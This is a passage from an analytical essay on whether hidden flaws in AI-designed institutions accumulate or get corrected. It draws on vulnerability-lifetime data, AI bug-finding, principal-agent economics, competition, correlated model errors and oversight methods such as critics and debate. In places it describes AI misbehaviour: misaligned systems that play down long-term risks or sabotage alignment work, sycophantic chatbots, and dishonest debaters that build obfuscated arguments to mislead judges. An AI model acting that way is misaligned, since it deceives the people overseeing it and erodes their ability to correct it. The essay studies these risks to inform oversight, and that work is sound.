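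A critic of *What failure looks like* told this story in 2019 to argue that people apply a new technique to everything, then abandon it where it doesn't work and patches keep failing. The critic added that people did not stop caring about love or justice just because computers were better at arithmetic. Others replied that Christiano's scenario begins only when AI runs most of the economy, which has no real precedent. They added that Dantzig could refuse to drink the vinegar, whereas a system that acts by itself may do harm before anyone has looked at its plan.

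Dantzig could also spot his computer's mistakes easily because they were ridiculous. He didn't need a measure of health to reject 500 gallons of vinegar. If the computer had recommended porridge, lentils and fish, but the diet lacked a vitamin that was missing from his data, he would probably have eaten it. If he had fallen ill a year later, he might have blamed something else. The software that chose hospital patients by predicted cost made this kind of mistake, because its lists looked plausible to doctors.

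Suppose Dantzig had trained the program on his friends' reactions, rewarding it for menus they didn't laugh at. The vinegar and the bouillon cubes would have disappeared. The menus might also have become healthier, if the program had good data on nutrition and his friends knew enough to prefer a healthy diet. Otherwise the program would have learned only to make menus look sensible, and he would no longer have seen the absurd answers that made him give up.

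Such answers are useful evidence about an objective, but an institution that patches them one at a time may overlook it. By the third or fourth ridiculous menu, Dantzig could reasonably suspect that he had described the problem badly. He didn't need a list of his patches, because he made them all himself and ate the results. In an office, different people may add patches over several years, and each of them may see only one mistake. The director could keep a list of every exception and extra rule that her staff had added to stop the case software from doing something foolish. A long list would suggest that the objective was wrong, and that it might also be causing harm that nobody had noticed.

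## Whether hidden flaws accumulate

When people review a fixed set of 1,000 flaws, the ones that remain are mostly hidden. A working institution keeps adding flaws, so the number it has at any time depends on how fast new ones arrive and how long each one lasts. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact.

Suppose an institution takes on λ new flaws a year, and people find and remove each existing flaw at a rate d per year. When d is small, it is roughly the chance that people will remove a given flaw within a year. For any d, the average flaw lasts 1/d years. An institution with S flaws gains λ a year and loses d·S, so the number stops growing when S = λ/d. An institution that starts with no flaws has (λ/d)(1 − e^(−dt)) after t years.

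| | New flaws a year (λ) | Detection rate (d) | Average life | After 10 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible flaws | 90 | 2 | 6 months | 45 | 45 |
| Hidden flaws | 10 | 0.02 | 50 years | 91 | 500 |
| Hidden flaws, better detection | 10 | 0.5 | 2 years | 20 | 20 |

The number of visible flaws gets close to its limit within two years, but the number of hidden flaws takes 35 years to get halfway to its limit. Throughout that time, flaws arrive faster than people remove them, so the pessimistic argument is correct on that point. The number will eventually level off unless λ keeps rising. AI could raise λ just by producing more designs. If an institution adopts three times as many designs and nothing else changes, the number of flaws will level off at three times the original limit.

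The institution can also reverse the accumulation in this model. If it raises d from 0.02 to 0.5 in the tenth year, its 91 hidden flaws fall to about 46 within two years and 26 within five. Pessimists therefore have to argue that d is low now and will stay low.

### Whether a large number of flaws does much harm

Once both counts reach their limits, the 500 hidden flaws do more total harm than the 45 visible ones if the average hidden flaw does more than 9% as much harm as the average visible one. Optimists expect hidden flaws to be mild, and software engineers have some evidence for this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that testers notice frequent failures sooner, so they tend to remove the faults behind them first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in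 5,000 years of running. An institution with 500 faults of that kind could expect one error every ten years.

Those faults are hard to find because they rarely have any effect. The fourteen-day rule at the tenants' office takes effect every week, but its flaw goes unnoticed because its failures look like successes.

The total harm also depends on whether flaws cancel out. Suppose 100 flaws each change the wait for a repair by one day. If each is independently as likely to lengthen the wait as to shorten it, together they will typically change it by about ten days. If they all lengthen it, they add 100 days. Unrelated mistakes by different clerks may largely cancel out, but flaws that come from the same target, or from AI systems with the same training, are more likely to change the wait in the same direction.

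Some flaws do most of their harm in combination with others. The confusing letter would be only a nuisance without the fourteen-day rule, and the rule would close few files if the letter were clear. Harm from combinations could grow much faster than the number of flaws, because 20 flaws form 190 pairs and 500 flaws form 124,750.

An institution may also replace a system before its flaws matter. If it replaces each system after five years on average, and the flaws go with it, the removal rate for hidden flaws rises from 0.02 to 0.22 and their limit falls from 500 to 45. This assumes that the new systems don't bring in extra flaws. Replacement also works better for faulty code than for a faulty objective. If a city buys new case software and again asks for a better closure rate, it keeps the faulty objective.

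### What a quiet record proves

An institution that has run for years without trouble may seem to have few serious flaws. If something fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Showing that failures are very rare takes an enormous number of trials. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

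Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the testing nearly enough. Extrapolating from one program's test results, Butler and Finelli estimated that it would need 17 repairs to reach comparable reliability, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 42 years, even if the tests ran 1,000 times faster than normal use. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which most models of software testing leave out.

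Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. They argued that a person with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for ten years without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another ten. They applied the same reasoning to design methods. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after eight good redesigns, the ninth has a 90% chance of being good.

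Engineers hoped to get round these limits by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But experiments found a much smaller improvement, partly because an input that is difficult for one team tends to be difficult for the others. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also reflects how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by testing.

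A tenants' office doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, but it has the more basic problem that the 3/n bound covers only failures the test would detect. Butler and Finelli noted that a tester has to determine whether each answer is correct as well as run the program. If people detect only a fraction s of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(n·s).

Suppose the office closes 300 files and receives no complaints. If every harmed tenant would complain, the director can be fairly sure that fewer than 1% suffered harm. If only one in 20 would complain, that upper limit rises to 20%. If the letter prevents every complaint, even a million files without complaints would set no upper limit. The files may also not be independent. If the office closed them all during one mild autumn, they give little evidence about what the same rule will do in a hard winter.

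### How long security flaws last in software

No one keeps a register of flawed objectives in institutions. The best data on flaws that go unnoticed for years probably come from open-source software, whose public records show when programmers added and changed each line of code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) uses these records to estimate the lifetimes of more than 5,000 security vulnerabilities in 11 projects.

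The average vulnerability lasted 1,501 days, or about four years, before someone fixed it. The average ranged from about two years in the web browser Chromium to almost nine in the network tool Tcpdump. An exponential distribution fitted the lifetimes well, as it would if d were constant. The overall average implies d is about 0.24 a year. With ten new flaws a year, the limit would be about 41, far below the 500 in the pessimistic example.

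Alexopoulos and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of vulnerability within the three largest projects, and concluded that people seem to find them in random order. This counts against a sharp division between flaws that are easy to find and those that are nearly impossible to find. But the data contain only flaws that somebody found. If d is 0.02, a flaw has an 18% chance of being found within ten years, so most such flaws would be missing from the data. The true average lifetime could be much longer than four years.

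The trend over time is ambiguous. Each year, vulnerabilities were about 43 days older when people fixed them. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that programmers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them, because the distribution of lifetimes had kept its shape. But programmers might also have been adding fewer flaws and working through a backlog of old ones. The researchers also saw hopeful signs. In Chromium, for example, the code was aging faster than the vulnerabilities people found in it, which suggests that some old code had become fairly safe.

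*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, provides more direct evidence against accumulation. It covers 22 years of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD and nine years in the browser Firefox. Both became more secure, although newer developers were not necessarily writing safer code.

Better tools did not always have a measurable effect. Around 2016, open-source projects widely adopted fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to uncover a wave of old vulnerabilities in Linux, and those found afterward to have shorter lifetimes, but they saw no such change. Yet one fuzzing tool had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux. Most of those bugs never received an official vulnerability number, so the lifetime data may have missed much of the benefit.

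### When detection suddenly improves

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. The bug was therefore present for nearly all of the 22 years over which Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD became more secure. A system can improve overall and still contain a serious flaw that nobody has found.

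Microsoft researchers got similar results with Linux. According to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*, one researcher and one intern spent three months examining parts of Linux with an unreleased AI tool. They reported 59 bugs with an average age of more than eight years, including three that were over 20 years old. In the earlier data, Linux vulnerabilities lasted 4.7 years on average. The two groups of bugs are not strictly comparable, and Linux has aged, but the difference is what one would expect if the earlier data had missed many of the longest-lived flaws.

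These discoveries also show that d can rise quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave about 50 partner organisations access to Mythos Preview. Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. In the invented example, a tenfold rise in d would lower the limit for hidden flaws from 500 to 50.

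But d covers removal as well as discovery, and removal has not kept up. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said that its count came early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and probably missed some fixes, but acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* was more suspicious of the figures and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. An institution could face the same bottleneck. If it can repair 20 flaws a year and suddenly discovers 100, the repairs will take five years even if it finds no more, and longer if other systems have come to depend on the flaws.

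Mozilla is much more optimistic. *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that people will finally be able to find them all. Mozilla points out that AI has not yet found any bug in Firefox that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It attributes this partly to Firefox being divided into parts so that people can reason about whether each is correct.

An institution that AI has designed may not have such a convenient structure. Security researchers can often prove that a vulnerability is real by building an attack that works, but nobody can test the closure target that way. An AI system could search every rule in the tenants' office and find that each does exactly what its designers intended. To recognise the fourteen-day rule as a flaw, it would need to know that the tenants want repairs.

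### Whether slow problems leave time to respond

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that gradual problems are less urgent than sudden ones in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He compares the paper's scenario with an AI takeover or a coup carried out with AI, which people might recognise too late and whose perpetrators would resist them. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to understand what was happening, and they could use powerful AI to help, so he concludes that much of the work on it can wait.

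Davidson also doubts that mildly misaligned AI would stay misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking far faster than people, would spend those years working on alignment. If they were not sabotaging the work, they would have no reason to stop people from improving oversight of them, so people would probably notice that something was wrong. He also expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers.

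In the model, a flaw's chance of discovery within T years is 1 − e^(−dT), where d is the yearly discovery rate. If d is 0.24, as the software data suggest, people have a 91% chance of finding and removing a given flaw within ten years. If d is 0.02, the chance is 18% within ten years and 63% within 50. Extra time doesn't help if nothing would ever reveal the flaw.

Davidson's argument works best when the harm grows and somebody measures it. Suppose the share of flats with working boilers falls by one percentage point a year, while weather and chance move it up or down by about three points. No single year would look alarming, but a comparison over 10 or 15 years would probably reveal the decline, and the city would have time to act before most boilers had failed. If the city counts only closed files, the decline will never appear in its figures.

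People may also waste the time they have. In October 2026, programmers were repairing a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Infobae's *Una inteligencia artificial encontró en dos días cómo explotar una falla* (2026) traces the problem to a security researcher's warning in July 2004. PHP's developers partly fixed a related problem in 2020 and left a similar one unfixed in 2024. An attack seemed too tedious to be a practical danger. ITPro, however, gives the flaw's age as almost 15 years.

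Researchers then applied a language model to PHP on 30 July 2026 and had a working attack by 1 August. Their success supports Davidson's expectation that AI will help people find old problems. It also shows that a slow problem can become urgent within days. Booth (2026) reported in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that attempted attacks surged as details leaked and researchers hurried to repair the flaw.

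Davidson himself sketches a version of gradual disempowerment that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, people gain an advantage over one another by relying on somewhat misaligned AI, and come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risks. These systems are reliable on questions people can check, so users have little reason to distrust them about the future and become less likely to look for the problem as time passes.

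In any case, some of the work has to be done soon because it depends on evidence that will disappear. The director can inspect boilers next year, but she won't be able to count how many were working before the redesign.

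## Whether competition removes hidden flaws

Suppose the city closes the tenants' office and lets each tenant choose among several private agencies instead. The city pays an agency a yearly fee for every tenant who signs up. An agency whose letters confuse people will lose tenants to one that gets boilers repaired, even if no manager at either agency ever measures the temperature of a flat. Optimists expect competition to remove many hidden flaws in this way. Their argument has four premises:

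1. A flawed objective serves someone badly.
2. That person can tell.
3. That person can go elsewhere.
4. The loss of custom forces the supplier to repair the flaw.

If all four hold, competition can correct a flaw that nobody in charge understands. A tenant who changes agencies needs to know only that her flat is cold. The agency she leaves may never find out that the fourteen-day rule was to blame, but if it doesn't change, it will shrink and better agencies will take its place. When tenants leave because of their boilers, the agency also loses revenue, which managers watch closely.

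How fast this happens depends on how many customers notice the flaw and leave. If 10% of a flawed agency's customers leave each year and nobody replaces them, it will lose half its customers in under seven years. If only 1% leave each year, that will take 69 years.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but the customer may not be the person the flaw harms. Hospitals bought the software that predicted patients' costs, and it did so well, but the patients it overlooked had not chosen it. If landlords chose the agencies, competition might even favour the agency with the most confusing letter.

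### Hanson's reply to Christiano

Hanson (2019) argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists know about agents. When neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn a rent, meaning pay beyond what it would take to hire him, and the principal may get less of what she wants. Hanson thought it plausible that both losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. In that case, a principal who now gets 90 out of a possible 100 would get about 900 if AI raised the possible total to 1,000. Her loss would grow from 10 to about 100, but she would still be ten times better off.

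Competition matters in Hanson's argument because principals have more trouble when an agent is unique, when he can hide what he does from other agents, and when agents can easily coordinate. Hanson found no evidence that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He pointed out that most models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically predict "limited and modest" losses. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers. It is far from obvious that more capable ministers would leave the child worse off, and Hanson suspected they would leave the child better off. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to argue for it.

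Edward V of England was twelve when he lost his throne in 1483 to his uncle and protector. We can't conclude that a less clever uncle would have been safer, since adult kings have also lost their thrones to advisers. But ministers serve a child king well only if something restrains them, such as a court, a rival or an army.

Alexis Carlier and Davidson examined Hanson's argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They searched for models of a principal who reasons less well than her agent, and asked specialists, but found only two papers. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they can't show how often an agent would surprise her. Carlier and Davidson also called the models brittle, because their conclusions can depend heavily on particular assumptions. They still thought that new models might show how large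 AI agents' rents would be, and that competition could keep those rents down because copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker.

In the discussion of Carlier and Davidson's essay, Hanson replied that people can call any theory brittle or limited. He added, in comments collected in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do. He argued that if the standard models had failed to explain many real problems for that reason, economists would have had every opportunity to write better ones. Carlier and Davidson had spoken to economists who thought such models teach little because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

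The disagreement with Christiano is narrower than it looks, because he told Carlier and Davidson that his story did not need unusually large rents. AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents until they had more influence over the future than people did, even as people grew richer. Carlier and Davidson also relay a point from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that favours Hanson. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have used more and more proxies and optimised them harder, yet life has kept getting better.

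Even if Hanson is right that the loss is limited, it doesn't follow that anyone finds its cause. The principal who gets 900 out of 1,000 may be losing the other 100 to flaws she never discovers. Hanson also assumes that what the principal can see stays the same. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a more capable agent helps a principal who stays as well informed as before, but she can end up worse off if his designs also become too hard for her to follow.

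The usual remedies may also work less well. Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson that agency models assume someone can enforce contracts, which may not be true of very powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson thought people would quickly stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to contracts. But an agency with a flawed objective may not break its contract if the contract pays it for closing files. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough for AI agents that act very fast, operate on a large scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

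### Whether customers can tell

Economists have studied customers who know less than their suppliers at least since 1970, when George Akerlof published an article about second-hand cars. He supposed that sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't. The same reasoning applies to office software. Suppose half the systems on sale are sound. A sound system costs 80 to supply and is worth 100 to a city, while a flawed one costs 30 and is worth 40. Cities that can't tell them apart will pay at most 70, the average value. Suppliers of sound systems can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market and only flawed systems remain. Once cities realise this, they will pay at most 40.

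Akerlof's sellers know the quality of their cars, but a company that sells an AI-designed system may not know that the system's objective is flawed. It has little reason to find out, because making the system sound would cost 50 more and no city would pay extra for an improvement it can't see. Warranties and reputations help in the car market because buyers eventually discover that a car is a lemon.

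Some buyers never discover the flaw. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term credence goods for things whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. A patient who recovers from an operation may never know whether she needed it. The software that chose patients for extra care was a credence good for the hospital, which could check its predictions of cost but couldn't easily see who would have benefited from a nurse. A tenants' agency is a credence good for a city that sees only closed files, but not for the tenant, who knows whether her boiler works. The city would therefore get more out of competition by letting tenants choose the agency than by choosing it for them.

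Customers can also prefer the flaw. Cheng and colleagues found that users preferred flattering chatbots, which gives companies that compete for satisfied users a reason to make their chatbots more flattering.

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why an honest competitor may not profit from telling customers about hidden costs. Its main example is a hotel that advertises cheap rooms and overcharges for parking and telephone calls. Printer makers used a similar strategy. Over a printer's life, ink cost ten times as much as the printer itself, but only 3% of owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

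Suppose a service costs 100 to supply and carries a hidden fee of 30, which costs the firm nothing. Naive buyers, who make up 80% of the market, ignore the fee when they choose a firm and then pay it. Informed buyers avoid the fee, but they would pay 10 to be spared the effort. The firm collects an average of 0.8 × 30 = 24 in fees from each customer, so competition drives its posted price down to 100 − 24 = 76. A rival with no hidden fee has to charge 100.

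| | Expected cost at the hidden-fee firm | Actual cost there | Cost at the honest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | 76 | 106 | 100 |
| Informed buyer | 86 | 86 | 100 |

Naive buyers choose the firm with the hidden fee because they compare 76 with 100. If the honest rival explains the fee to them, they become informed buyers and compare 86 with 100, so they still don't switch. The rival has saved each of them 20 without gaining any customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. It can persist even with many competitors and free advertising, although economists such as Shapiro expected rivals to educate each other's customers. The curse requires enough naive buyers. If they made up less than a third of the market, the discount would be below 10, and informed buyers would do better with the honest rival.

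A flaw in an AI system's objective differs from a hidden fee in ways that support both sides of the dispute. Gabaix and Laibson define a shrouded attribute as one that a firm hides but could reveal at almost no cost. A firm can't reveal a flaw it hasn't found, and rivals can't advertise against a flaw they don't know about, so competition is weaker than in their model. But hidden fees pay for a discount, while a flaw may save the supplier nothing. If a flawed system costs as much to run as a sound one, an honest rival doesn't need to charge more. Buyers also can't avoid some flaws. In the fee example, an informed buyer who couldn't avoid the fee would pay 106 by staying, and so would switch to the rival at 100.

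The tenants' agencies are fairly close to the hidden-fee case. Closing files costs less than getting boilers repaired, so a flawed agency could spend the savings on gifts for new clients. A tenant who knows about the fourteen-day rule could take the gift, reply to every letter promptly and get her boiler repaired. The people who understood the flaw best would have no reason to leave the agency, and the flaw would keep harming tenants who didn't know the rule.

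### Whether customers can go elsewhere

In his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to poor service by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman repeated his charge that economists had stressed exit and neglected voice.

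Exit does little to correct a fault that every supplier shares, as Hirschman recognised. Suppose the city has four agencies, each with 10,000 tenants, and all four use the confusing letter. Every year 1,000 dissatisfied tenants leave each agency and spread evenly among the other three. Each agency loses 1,000 clients and gains 1,000, so its revenue stays the same and its managers see no reason to change anything. If the city had only one agency, those 4,000 tenants might complain to it instead of leaving.

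A departing customer also tells the supplier very little, so an agency that loses clients may decide that it needs better advertising. Voice, by contrast, is "rich in information", as *Models of Man and Models of Policy* puts it in discussing Hirschman. It also notes that exit gives firms an easy way to get rid of their most demanding customers. Those customers are probably also the most likely to notice a subtle flaw.

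Some evidence suggests that competition makes people complain less. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, found that theory alone could not settle how competition affects complaints, but their data on complaints about local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's view. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, developed a model in which customers are more likely to speak up when few firms dominate a market, and tested it on tweets to major American airlines. Neither study was about AI or hidden objectives. But if competition leads people to leave instead of complaining, it may take away the information people need to trace a flaw to its cause.

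People who deal with a government office often can't switch to another one. A tenant can't take her file to the office in the next city, and a taxpayer or defendant can't choose a different government. People can emigrate, but few will do so because of a badly designed letter. Competition between states does little to help them, because in Christiano's story it is one reason no country dares to slow down.

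People who can change suppliers may still get the same mistakes from a different AI system. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models that picked wrong answers at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The newest models in the study date from 2024.

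Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm ranked applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from 20, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. Variety among the models still helped a great deal, because if every firm had used the same model for the same job, all of them would have rejected the same 75%. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if firms shared models, since the strongest candidates had several offers to choose from.

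The problem persists in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the market nearly always offered a correct answer, but a customer who followed the majority would often have missed it. Sometimes no supplier offers a correct answer, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reported 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong.

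These studies measured only wrong exam answers, which are not the same as flawed objectives. Their results warn more directly about AI reviewers, which may accept the mistakes they would make themselves. Institutions can also end up with the same objective without sharing software. If four cities ask four different AI companies to improve their closure rates, each city may get a letter that makes tenants give up.

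### Rivals who gain by exposing a flaw

The honest firm in the hidden-fee example gains nothing by exposing the fee because its profit depends on winning customers. But an investor who has bet that a company's shares will fall can profit from publishing the company's faults, even if no customer leaves. Some large companies also look for faults in their competitors' products because they depend on those products themselves. Since 2014, Google has paid a team, Project Zero, to search for security flaws in widely used software, including Apple's and Microsoft's. If the maker doesn't fix a flaw within 90 days, the team normally publishes it.

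Insurers have a different motive, since they pay for accidents whether or not the customer understands what caused them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers had long designed their cars to do well in the older frontal tests. Only three of the first 11 midsize luxury cars in the new test earned one of the top two ratings. Carmakers then strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport-utility vehicles that all had the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

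The new test revealed a danger the old ones had missed, and carmakers responded quickly. But several had improved the tested side of their cars more than the other. The institute discovered this by running another test, which it had reason to do because injured passengers cost insurers money too. An insurer would have much less interest in a confusing letter, because a tenant who gives up on a repair makes no insurance claim.

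In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. It also found some sycophancy in both companies' models, except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that in one set of factual tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 avoided many false statements by refusing to answer up to 70% of the time.

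These models are now old, but the exercise is still a relevant example of rivals comparing results from different tests. Each company had tests that the other had not designed its models to pass. Each also had a commercial interest in finding faults in the other's models, although it had to expect the other's report to show faults in its own. Both companies had to agree to take part, and they may be less willing when a finding could lose them a large contract. They also tested the models in artificial situations, and neither examined what happens after a city has built a model's advice into its forms, bonuses and training manuals.

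Rivals can sometimes expose that kind of flaw without access to the software. An opposition politician who wants the mayor's job has a strong motive to find out what the mayor's redesign did, and voters don't need to leave the city to act on what she finds. She could ask 200 tenants with closed files to let her check their boilers. If half were cold, she could publish that number without knowing about the fourteen-day rule. The director would still have to find the rule, but she would know something was wrong.

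## Whether AI reviewers can restore human judgement

A politician who checks 200 boilers may learn that the redesign failed, but she won't learn why. The director could ask an AI adviser to read every rule, letter and bonus scheme in the office and explain what is wrong with them. If the adviser is competent and truthful, the director only has to understand the fault it points out, not the whole design.

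The optimists' strongest argument is that AI reviewers could help approvers evaluate what they approve, because it addresses the claim that they can't. In the example from Aghion and Tirole's model, the director's benefit fell to 0.31 when she was rarely informed and the designer's interests mostly differed from hers. An adviser that gave her accurate information about nine designs in ten would raise it to 0.93 without changing her legal powers.

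### The case from truthful advice

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2019 reply to Christiano. He somewhat expected people to solve the measurement problem in *What failure looks like* by default. To him, the story seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, whereas people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it.

Shulman argued that people would use fairly aligned AI to repair the damage, which also implies that a partly aligned world would not last. Another commenter objected that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people asked it to solve alignment. Shulman's plan would be most plausible if people could check the system's solutions, but then supervising it would have been fairly easy all along.

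In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson extends the argument to people who hold formal power. He asks how the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies could lose power if AI were aligned. They would have legal authority, wealth and truthful assistants to warn them of what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson doesn't mind if AI does nearly all the work of government, because a well-aligned AI could give people more effective control than they have now. He also thinks many problems of oversight would be fixable if every citizen had an AI that represented their political interests.

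In reply to similar arguments, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* has said that loyal AI representatives might still fail to stop an arms race, because each side's AI diplomat might be clever enough to find new ways of threatening the others. So even if everyone has truthful advice, they may not be able to act on it together.

Davidson accepts that his argument is much weaker if alignment remains unsolved. But like Shulman, he doubts that partial misalignment would last. He describes "two basins of attraction", in which AI systems are either aligned enough to help make their successors better or too misaligned to make much progress.

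A simple calculation shows why a halfway state might not last. Suppose each generation of AI would have 20% more flaws than the last because it is more complicated, but existing AI systems help people remove some of them. The number of flaws stays constant only if people remove exactly a sixth of them. If they remove 30%, the number is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 each generation and falls to about 3% of its original level after 20 generations. If they remove only 10%, it is multiplied by 1.08 each generation and more than quadruples after 20.

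This calculation treats all flaws alike. Suppose instead that in each generation AI helps people remove 30% of the flaws they can measure and none of those they can't. After 20 generations the measurable flaws have almost disappeared, while the others have multiplied by 38. People looking at their indicators would think they were in the good basin. AI advice therefore has to help people find flaws that their existing measures miss.

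### Critics that point out errors

The simplest kind of AI reviewer is a critic. It reads a design produced by another AI system and lists specific faults, and a person checks each one. This saves work if a fault is easier to check than to find. The director might read the office manual for a month without connecting the fourteen-day rule to the confusing letter. If a critic reported that most closed files belonged to tenants who had never replied, she could check this by telephoning 20 of them in an afternoon.

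*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an early test of CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge the code required, and the researchers acknowledge that better human reviewers exist.

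A critic's usefulness also depends on who judges its criticisms. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI models in every role. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. A second model of the same strength decided whether it agreed and explained why, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judge also assessed answers using only the first model's arguments.

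Adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five combinations of models. It made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three that improved, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before, which is the kind of improvement an office needs when its reviewer rubber-stamps decisions.

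The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two combinations where it did not help, the judges checked much less once they had a critic and tended to summarise its opinion instead. Dell'Acqua's recruiters similarly failed to make good use of a good adviser. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and the experiment used only problems whose answers a computer could check. But a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, which suggests that the method needs little computation.

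### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method in 2018, in which two equally capable AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. A model that defends a false answer has to rely on a false claim somewhere, and its opponent can win by exposing that claim.

Suppose the case for a design rests on 1,024 claims, one of which is false. The director can't check them all. But if the opposing debater says which half contains the false claim, then which half of that half, and so on, ten rounds will leave only one claim for her to check. The method works only if the opponent can locate the false claim. A dishonest debater may be able to make an argument so tangled that nobody can find the faulty step. Theorists call this the obfuscated-arguments problem and have proposed more complicated forms of debate to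 reduce it.

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in studies from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate with debate than with a lone adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser caused many of the human judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. In some of these studies, though, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit of debate may have come from quoting that text.

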